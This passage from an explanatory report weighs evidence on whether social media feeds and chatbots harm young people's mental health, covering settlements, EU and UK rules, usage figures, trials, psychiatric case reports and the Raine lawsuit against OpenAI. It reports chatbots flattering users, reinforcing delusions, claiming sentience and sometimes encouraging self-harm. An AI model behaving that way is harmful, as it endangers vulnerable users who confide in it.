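- no access between midnight and 6 am;
- fewer notifications at night and during school;
- stronger age checks and parental controls;
- like counts hidden by default;
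- the option of a feed that is not personalised.

The last of these concerns the recommender algorithm directly, and Meta agreed to it weeks after Biedscheid had refused to interfere with ranking. A company can accept terms that a court might not be able to impose. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes critics who object to the deal, arguing that some of its terms would be unconstitutional if a law or court order required them.

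### Why the settlement doesn't answer the question of cause

Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge made no finding that its apps had harmed anyone. The settlement does not release the claims of individuals or school districts, and it expressly sets no standard of care outside the participating places. A family suing Meta must still prove that its platforms harmed their child.

The size of the payment is also weak evidence of harm. Suppose a company is certain its product is harmless but sees a 5% chance of losing $300 billion at trial. Its expected loss is $15 billion, so it might reasonably pay that much to avoid the risk. Settling also avoids further testimony. Mark Zuckerberg was due to appear but never took the stand.

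The states' shares of the settlement also seem to depend on more than the harm done. Tennessee, which was in the middle of its own trial, will receive more than $752 million (Masters, *Tennessee to Receive More Than $752 Million in Landmark Meta Settlement*), while Virginia, which has more people, announced a share of $353 million.

State officials compared the deal with the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. The legal strategies were similar, since states accused both industries of hiding what they knew, but the scientific case against smoking was much stronger.

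### The European duty to assess risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, including those from their recommender algorithms. These risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on children, public health, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce these risks, which may include changing the algorithm. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

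The word "foreseeable" lowers the burden of proof considerably, because a company can break the law before its product harms anyone. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and that August the Commission made the withdrawal binding without having to identify a user who had become addicted.

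In February 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its main app's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommender system could harm users. In the Commission's view, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night, and TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the app's basic design, including the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings. They do not establish a breach, because a company can respond before the Commission decides.

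The Commission opened a case against Meta in May 2024 on similar grounds. It suspected that the algorithms and design of Facebook and Instagram might encourage addictive behaviour in children and draw them into "rabbit holes" of similar posts.

Audits are much more useful in these cases than in an injury claim, because Article 35 is about safeguards, and Amnesty International's French accounts showed that TikTok's safeguards could fail. The Commission needs only enough evidence to show a risk, not proof that the sad videos those accounts received would have made a real child ill.

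### The British list of harmful posts

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lists the posts from which platforms must protect children most strictly: pornography, and posts that encourage, promote or give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms must assess how likely children are to encounter such posts, taking their algorithms into account, and use proportionate systems to prevent it. Ofcom, the regulator, doesn't have to prove that these posts cause harm, because Parliament has already decided that children should not see them.

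Under Ofcom's codes of practice, which took effect in July 2025, platforms with a significant risk of harmful posts should filter them out of children's recommended feeds. Companies that break the Online Safety Act face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom had concluded that recommender systems were the main route by which children reached harmful material. Its evidence included interviews in which children and young people who had seen posts about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders described them as common and often unsought. Such interviews are good evidence about how posts reach children, but they can't measure how many children the posts harm.

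Content that Parliament did not list in the Online Safety Act counts as harmful to children only if it is of a type that presents "a material risk of significant harm" to an appreciable number of them. Most of the videos the Molly Rose Foundation counted in its audit expressed despair without encouraging self-harm, and such videos largely fall under this test. Whether they cause harm is therefore still open to dispute, though they are the posts a recommender algorithm is most likely to show a sad teenager in bulk.

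### Acting before proof

The best argument for acting early is that a small effect can matter more to a government than to a court. The effect on depression in the 2020 Facebook trial is far too small to win a claimant's case. But if 100,000 of a million teenagers would be depressed anyway, the same relative risk, about 1.07, would add about 7,000 cases. The trial studied adults who left Facebook completely, so a daily limit would probably prevent fewer.

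Proof about self-harm might also never come, because the companies that could cheaply run a large enough trial have little reason to, and requiring proof before regulating would give them a reason not to. While regulators wait, children pass through the ages at which they may be most vulnerable.

Rules based on weak evidence can impose heavy burdens and achieve little. A platform may have to check every user's age to find the children. States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, objected to the settlement's "invasive" age checks and to limits that ignore children's individual needs. An isolated teenager may lose support that she can't find elsewhere. Others may switch apps, or keep using the restricted ones as most Australian under-16s did in the first months of their country's age limit.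 Rules can also do harm, as the toxicity filter did in the 2026 trial, so there is reason to test even those that seem obviously good.

These objections apply most strongly to bans and universal age checks, which heavily burden many people and are hard to undo. Stopping notifications at 2 am takes very little away from teenagers, and a company can reverse it in a day if it doesn't help. It makes sense to require less evidence for a rule like that than for a ban or a universal age check.

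Governments could also learn more from the rules they adopt. Bracy reports in *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* that Meta has agreed to help set up an independent research foundation and to share data from users who consent. But users who choose the non-personalised feed will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups will not show the effect of ranking. If the states had instead required Meta to make that feed the default in randomly chosen counties first, researchers could have compared hospital admissions for self-harm there with admissions elsewhere.

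## Evidence on chatbots: usage data, trials and case reports

Researchers who study social media feeds have spent years trying to find out what each user saw. Chatbot companies usually store both sides of each conversation, so this record already exists. But research on chatbots is much newer, and consists mainly of companies' counts of distressed users, trials that lasted a few weeks, and psychiatrists' reports of patients whose delusions grew while they used a chatbot. No published trial appears to have tested whether chatbots change how many people harm themselves.

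### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A chatbot generates its own words, whereas a recommender algorithm chooses among posts that other people have written. Chatbot cases therefore avoid one of the hardest problems in the social media cases, which has been separating the effect of the ranking from the effect of the posts. It is also easier to show what the product exposed a user to, because a transcript records what the chatbot said and when.

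Reverse causation is even harder to rule out with a chatbot than with a social media feed, because a chatbot reacts to every sentence the user types and not just to what they watch. Someone who writes despairing messages will usually get replies about despair, so the exposure follows their mood from minute to minute. This makes it hard to tell whether the conversation affected their mental state or reflected it.

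Chatbot users are also hard to compare. Thousands of teenagers may watch the same video, but hardly any two users get the same series of replies from a chatbot, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. Researchers therefore have to sort messages into types, such as flattery or advice to seek help, or compare users of one version of the chatbot with users of another. Companies replace their versions every few months, so a sound finding about one may be out of date before it is published.

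Chats are also private, which may be why some people type things they would tell no one. A friend who sees a worrying post on social media can step in, but nobody else is present in a chat. This privacy makes it difficult to choose a counterfactual. A teenager who writes to ChatGPT at 3 am might otherwise have woken a parent, searched the web or lain awake alone, and using the chatbot could be worse than waking a parent but better than lying awake.

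### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

Survey estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for support vary. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 12% of American teenagers did so. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German hospital clinic, cites estimates of roughly 25% to 50% for mental health use, but some of these come from surveys that included only people who already used chatbots.

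The best-known figures on distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company wrote guides that define the signs of each kind of risk, and its detection system flagged users and messages that fitted them. Platformer put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, which gives the third column of this table:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
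|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

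Signs this rare are hard to count, because the people a system flags by mistake can outnumber the real cases it finds. If five of 10,000 users express suicidal intent in a given week, and the system finds four of them but wrongly flags 11 others, it will report 15 people, or 0.15%, when the true share is 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledged the problem but published no error rates with its estimate, so outsiders can't correct for it. The true share could also be higher than the estimate, because the count leaves out people who only hint at their intentions. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable, so a lower figure in future would not necessarily mean fewer suicidal users.

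Even an exact count of conversations about suicidal feelings would not show how the chatbot affects its users. Many people who feel suicidal look for somebody to tell, so there could be 1.2 million such conversations a week whether the chatbot harms these people, helps them or makes no difference.

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first figures on teenagers, which measured time spent rather than distress. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours at a stretch. If harm falls mainly on the heaviest users, the average is the wrong measure, since 2% of 10 million teenagers would be 200,000 people. OpenAI also reported that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some of those conversations would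 have ended anyway, so to measure the reminder's effect the company would need to compare them with similar conversations that had no reminder.

### Deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, and using it made no difference to anyone, the expected number would be:

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 deaths a year, or about 1,400 a week

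Some of these people would have discussed their feelings with ChatGPT beforehand. If one in 20 did, investigators could find 3,600 transcripts a year in which someone talked to a chatbot about suicide and later died, even if no reply had changed the outcome. Case counts alone therefore cannot show that chatbots cause suicide.

Case reports also can't show that chatbots are safe. A product that raised the risk of suicide by 5% would cause 3,600 more deaths a year, and one that lowered it by 5% would prevent as many, but news reports wouldn't reveal either change. To detect one, researchers would need to know the suicide rate among comparable people who don't use a chatbot, or who use a different version of it.

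The estimate of 72,000 is rough because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. Suicide rates differ severalfold between countries and are much lower among young teenagers than adults, and people in distress may be more likely to use a chatbot. But even 30,000 expected deaths a year would far exceed the number that families and reporters have linked to chatbots.

The calculation shows that flagged conversations are a weak warning sign. Even if all 1,400 people who die in a week had been among the 1.2 million users with explicit signs, only about one flagged user in 860 would die that week. Any safeguard acts almost entirely on people who would have survived the week without it, so it matters whether it makes them feel better or worse. The calculation doesn't settle individual cases. Bereaved families' lawyers rely on transcripts because they can contain evidence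 about a particular death that population rates can't supply.

### Trials of ChatGPT and therapy chatbots

The largest trial of ChatGPT and emotional well-being compares versions of the product. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to pick their own topics, discuss a set personal topic each day or discuss a set impersonal one. This made nine groups.

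The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These are some of their estimates, where a positive number means a worse result:

| Comparison | Did chance decide it? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
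| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

The differences are small. If the estimates are in points on the questionnaires' scales, 0.04 on the 1-to-4 loneliness scale is about 0.05 standard deviations. The voice results need some caution because the researchers adjusted them for time spent, and the type of voice affected how long people talked (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text). Adjusting for something the random assignment changed can bring back the bias that randomising removes.

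The results on time spent are the most relevant to fears about heavy use, but the trial did not randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT. Participants who talked to it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. Longer use may not have been the cause, because a participant whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. The trial also covered a narrow range of use, since participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

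Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Every group used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, was responsible. The trial can show whether one version of ChatGPT is slightly better than another, but not whether people would be better off without it. Its main outcomes did not include depression or self-harm.

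Reported changes have been much larger for therapy chatbots. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to a waiting list or to Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers trained on material from established psychotherapy. Among Therabot's users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety by 31% and eating disorder concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

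Those percentages are the changes among users, not the effect of Therabot. People often seek help when they feel worst and then improve on their own, so the effect is the difference between the users' improvement and the waiting group's. If the waiting group's depressive symptoms had fallen by 20%, for example, Therabot would account for about 31 of the 51 percentage points. Therabot's advantage over the waiting group was statistically significant, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are untreated, and some may put off looking for other help.

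The Therabot trial is evidence that a chatbot can relieve symptoms under supervision, and so that talking to software is not inherently harmful. The result does not extend to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not build as a treatment. The trial's researchers warned that without clinicians' oversight such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist among the first to warn that chatbots might feed delusions, is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far" and wants chatbot therapy to meet the same standards as other treatments.

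### Companion chatbots

Companies also sell companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises several experiments, lasting up to a week, which suggest that these chatbots temporarily relieve loneliness. In one set, a companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a chatbot built for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting a companion daily reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer, perhaps partly because the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A six-week study found that a wellness companion improved college students' well-being compared with students who did not receive it.

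These results depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. A companion chatbot may well be better for a lonely student than an evening of YouTube but worse than an evening with another student, and over months it may replace some of the student's evenings with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI over a longer period. Those who relied on chatbots for companionship over time reported lower well-being, which the researchers linked to less contact with people.

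The study was not a trial, so people who were already losing friends may have been more likely to keep using the chatbot. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, about a year after the first, and 108 of those 439 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for dropout with a statistical model of who returns, which works only if it captures the reasons people drop out.

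*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared changes in the Reddit posts of companion users with changes in the posts of three control groups, to approximate a natural experiment. Companion users' posting frequency rose by about 50% relative to one control group but did not change significantly relative to another. Because this result depends on the choice of control group, it is a poor basis for a causal claim, and posting on Reddit is only an indirect measure of health.

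### Delusions in case reports and hospital records

Psychiatrists have written most about delusions, which are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) describes what is probably the first such case in a peer-reviewed journal. A woman came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself that ChatGPT could help her reach. Her chat log includes a warning that a full download of his mind was impossible, but also a claim that tools for digital resurrection were emerging.

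She had no history of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions. But she had gone several days without sleep, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who documented the case, sees three possible links between heavy chatbot use and psychosis in general. Heavy use may be a symptom of psychosis, as frequent showering is for one of his manic patients. It may cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise never have had it. Or it may make psychosis start sooner or become more severe in people who would have developed it anyway. Courts can count this last kind of harm, but the formula 1 − 1/RR only partly captures it.

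Other published cases suggest different answers:

- A man in his thirties had a manic episode in which a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The doctors attributed the episode to drugs (Shah and Morrin, 2026, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*).
- A 19-year-old man already had a diagnosis of psychosis, and was taking medication for it, when he began to spend most evenings with a chatbot. It can't have started his illness, although it may have worked against his treatment (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026, *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*).
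- A 13-year-old girl with delusions had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, and some replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which can point to a physical illness (Aquilina, 2026, *Digital Echo Chambers*).

Doctors publish unusual cases, and nobody writes up a patient whose chatbot use had nothing to do with his illness, or a user whom a chatbot talked out of a strange idea. Collecting more reports doesn't remove this selection bias. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a synthesis of cases, counts an expert letter and a literature review among its cases. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles about "AI psychosis"; six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users. Such evidence can suggest mechanisms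 but "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis", as *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes.

Hospital records are less selective because researchers can search every patient's. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Østergaard's team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their condition worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Other patients' notes described uses that seemed helpful, such as understanding their symptoms or easing loneliness.

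Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give a rate of harm because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. The search could find only what patients mentioned and clinicians wrote down. Østergaard calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg," but he also thinks part of the rise in such notes over time reflects staff becoming more aware of the technology. The researchers emphasise that the study does not document a direct causal link.

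*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, covering December 2022 to April 2026. Three raters read the notes of 73 patients with psychosis and judged that 28 had "AI psychosis". In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had mainly amplified an existing condition. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Psychiatrists have described delusions about machines since at least 1919, so a delusion about ChatGPT does not by itself show that ChatGPT contributed to it.

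Most of Vanderbilt's 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was more inclined to flatter and agree with users. This fits the idea that flattery reinforces delusions. But about 56% of the search period also came after the release, so a small majority of cases would fall after it even if their rate had never changed, and the number of people using chatbots was growing throughout. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional uses of ChatGPT also began to rise in May 2024, long before the subject attracted wide public attention, which makes press coverage a less likely explanation for the posts. Neither study had a comparison group of users who never received GPT-4o.

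The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of 391,562 messages from 19 people who shared their chat logs. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings in reply, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm.

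All 19 had reported psychological harm, or had relatives who did. Many came from a support group, others answered an invitation to a study of how chatbots might cause harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions. The sample therefore can't show how often long conversations end this way. Nor can it show whether 80% is unusual, because there were no logs from contented users to compare. Conversations tended to go on for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. Moore and colleagues leave open whether such messages hold people's attention or people already absorbed in a chatbot are more likely to write them.

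### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can also write the messages themselves and see how a chatbot replies, much as auditors use test accounts on TikTok. In one study described in the scoping review, Yeung and colleagues simulated users who expressed increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots reinforced these thoughts to varying degrees, and were more likely to do so when the user only implied the delusion. In a study covered by Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to prompts that suggested psychosis.

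*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that single questions are a limited test, because people who get into trouble with a chatbot tend to do so over days or weeks. A reply that seems kind on its own may be the fiftieth in a row to agree with a worsening idea. Moderators face a similar problem when they review dieting posts one by one.

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders judged 91% of replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. These scores measure how often replies met OpenAI's own definition of a good answer. Experts might not approve of the same share, since clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

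A dispute in October 2026 resembled the earlier one over TikTok audits. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the American non-profit Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account, and none of the parent accounts received an alert.

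OpenAI answered that alerts can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended before they did. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough for alerts to be active, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tests on a dozen accounts can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it fails in real families or how a bad reply affects a person.

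### Model updates as natural experiments

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering, then withdrew the update within days. It later retired the model. Both events changed the replies that a great many people received without their choosing it, as a natural experiment requires.

To use such an event, a researcher would need to know when each group of users got the new version. She would choose an outcome that publicity can't easily alter, such as emergency admissions for mania, and compare how it changed among early and late recipients. Braghieri and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between colleges that got Facebook at different times. The researcher would then repeat the comparison for an update that changed nothing important. If that update also seemed to raise admissions, the method would be flawed.

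*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) applied part of this approach to the removal of erotic role play from Replika, a companion app. Posts by Replika users that mentioned mental health rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%), and the share of negative posts rose significantly more than after a routine update. Upset people are more likely to post, so the figures don't show how many users suffered, but they do suggest that taking away a chatbot can itself cause distress. A study of GPT-4o's retirement would therefore have to follow people for months to separate distress at losing a familiar companion from any benefit of no longer talking to it.

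The April update poses a different problem because it lasted only a few days. Even among 800 million people, more than used ChatGPT at the time, about 800 would die by suicide in four ordinary days. That number would have to rise by about 14% to be reliably distinguishable from the number in the previous four days. Psychiatric admissions would be a better outcome to measure because they are more common than suicides, but delusions may take longer than a few days to develop.

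Researchers could also study the teenage version of ChatGPT. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed people in it if they state an age of 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Users whose estimates fall just on either side of the cut-off are probably very similar, yet they get different safeguards. If OpenAI gave researchers the estimates, they could compare these users' later health using a method called regression discontinuity.

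### Randomising a safeguard

A company can also create the comparison deliberately. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it says apply safety rules more consistently (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*). A company that introduces a change like this gradually could choose at random who gets it first, and nobody would have less protection than before.

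A chatbot trial would have to randomise people rather than conversations, because what someone reads in one conversation can affect what they write in the next. Each person would use the same version of the chatbot for a fixed period. The researchers would specify the outcomes in advance and analyse everyone in their assigned group, including those who stopped using the chatbot.

Such a trial would be smaller than one in the general population because people with explicit signs of suicidal intent are at much higher risk. If 5% of them would attempt suicide within a year under the old safeguard and 4% under the new one, about 6,700 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. OpenAI counts about 1.2 million such users a week, but it would need a way to find out about suicide attempts.

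If a company has good reason to think that a safeguard saves lives, withholding it from anyone for a few months is hard to defend ethically, but the company may be wrong. OpenAI estimates that its updates cut the rate of undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but this figure measures the replies, not what happened to users. A chatbot that ends the conversation and gives a helpline number might score well on such a measure and still leave someone feeling dismissed, just as hiding toxic posts in the 2026 trial left people more depressed.

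### Comparing weeks within one person's life

Epidemiologists developed another method, the self-controlled case series, to study the side effects of vaccines. It includes only people who have had the harm in question and asks whether it tended to happen during their exposed periods. Here the researchers would:

1. identify people who went to hospital for self-harm within a given year;
2. mark the weeks in which each person used a chatbot heavily;
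3. compare the rate of admissions in those weeks with the rate in the same people's other weeks.

With invented figures for 200 people, each of whom used a chatbot heavily for 10 weeks of the year:

| | Weeks observed | Admissions | Admissions per 1,000 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | 2,000 | 60 | 30.0 |
| Other weeks | 8,400 | 140 | 16.7 |

Admissions were 1.8 times as frequent in weeks of heavy use. As in the cohort study that compared children with themselves, constant factors such as genes cannot explain the difference.

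A change within the year could still explain the link between heavy chatbot use and self-harm. If a bereavement in March led someone to both, the method would wrongly attribute the self-harm to the chatbot. Researchers can check for this by looking at the fortnight before heavy use began, since a high rate of admissions then would suggest that the crisis came first. They could also replace heavy use with an exposure that people don't choose, such as the weeks after a model update.

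The method also assumes that the harm doesn't affect later exposure. If parents take away a child's phone after a hospital stay, they remove weeks in which the child might have used the chatbot heavily without coming to harm, so heavy use looks more dangerous than it is. After a suicide there are no later weeks, so researchers have to modify the calculation. No chatbot study appears to have used the method yet.

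### Linking conversations to health records

All these designs become more informative if researchers can match what a chatbot wrote to what then happened to the person. Patients would agree to share their chat logs and medical records. Somebody who didn't know the patients' histories would classify the messages, and the researchers would then check whether certain kinds of reply were more common before a relapse than in the logs of similar patients who stayed well.

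UCSF and Stanford University planned to begin a study of this kind in 2026, comparing the chat logs of people with mental illness with their treatment records. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict a crisis, so that companies could restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker can help predict a crisis without causing it. For example, messages sent at 4 am every night might predict mania because manic people sleep very little.

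Privacy is the main obstacle to obtaining chat logs, which can include things people have told nobody else and details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part. Paranoid patients may be the least willing to share their logs, although these would be among the most informative. Some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have written to it. If a user has died, relatives may not be able to open the account.

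Researchers also need information that only the company has, such as which model wrote each reply and which safeguards were active that day. Automated analysis could reduce the intrusion on users' privacy. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. OpenAI could run such a classifier, a hospital system could supply diagnoses, and an independent body could match the two sets of records and publish only totals. Outsiders would still need to check the classifier against conversations that users had agreed to let people read.

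An October 2025 article in Psychiatric Times reported no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms. Østergaard has proposed starting with careful case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. He is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, but considers his opinion uninteresting until somebody has tested it. Experiments could test it, but for ethical reasons they would probably enrol people at low risk, who may not react as a patient on the verge of psychosis would.

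## Lawsuits and official action over chatbots

Bereaved families have sued OpenAI and other chatbot companies, but by December 2026 no jury had decided any of these cases. The families have a written record of what the chatbot told the person who died, which families suing social media companies rarely have. A transcript can largely establish the first of the three links, because it shows which messages reached the user and when. It is weaker evidence that those messages made the person worse, and it can't show what the person would have done without them.

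### Two accounts of the same conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* sets out their case. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety, his numbness after two bereavements and his thoughts of suicide. His parents allege that GPT-4o, the version he used, affirmed those thoughts, discussed methods, drew him away from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

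They blame two changes to OpenAI's rules. The complaint alleges that in May 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to let users feel heard and never end the conversation. In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

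OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people had ignored his requests for help. OpenAI further argued that if anything could be called a cause of the death, Adam's misuse of the product had contributed to it, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

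Both sides quote figures from the same record. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The six-to-one ratio is weak evidence against ChatGPT, because ChatGPT writes longer messages than its users do, and a reply that gives the number of a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals is no better. If every referral had answered one of the 377 messages, roughly a quarter of those messages would have received one. More importantly, a hundred good replies in the winter may not offset a bad one on the last night, and a user who has seen the same advice many times may stop reading it.

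OpenAI also complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what the public may read.

### What the transcript shows at each link

The Russell family waited nearly five years for many of Molly's Instagram posts. Adam's parents quoted his chats in a lawsuit four months after he died, so they don't have to infer what he saw from test accounts or general research. The transcript still leaves one gap, because the published rules don't show when the model Adam used began to behave differently. To find out, his parents need OpenAI's records of the model version and hidden instructions behind each reply.

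The second link is whether the replies worsened Adam's mental state, and the sequence of messages offers some evidence that they did. His family describes a hopeful student who became steadily darker as he talked to ChatGPT. But if his depression was deepening for other reasons, he might also have written more, and more bleakly, over those months. His use rose after February 2025, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. To separate the effect of the rule change from that of Adam's illness, researchers would need to know whether other users with similar histories also began to talk to ChatGPT more about self-harm that month.

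The complaint also alleges a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. If this refers to the number of such messages, they only kept pace with his total use, which also rose about tenfold. If it refers to their share of his chats, the number rose about a hundredfold, which would show that the subject was taking over the conversations.

OpenAI's evidence that Adam was at risk before he used the chatbot also comes largely from what he typed, so it depends on a depressed teenager's memory of his earlier childhood. Medical or school records from before September 2024 would be better evidence for either side. Even if the company is right about his history, the chatbot's replies could still have made his illness worse, as the Russell inquest concluded about Instagram posts.

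The strongest sign of influence would be an idea that appeared first in the chatbot's replies and later in the user's own thinking. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT introduced him to dark philosophical ideas unprompted. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek idea of a life lived well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and Mathias wrote about the flourishing mind on the back of a painting. But the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Stoic emperor, so the book may have given him some of these ideas. The transcript can at least show who used each word first.

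Adam's final conversation with the chatbot took place a few hours before his mother found him, which is relevant to the third link, from his mental state to his death. The timing is consistent with the chatbot having influenced him, but people close to suicide may confide in whatever is available, so we would expect some of them to be talking to a chatbot in those hours even if it had no effect.

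### What would have happened otherwise

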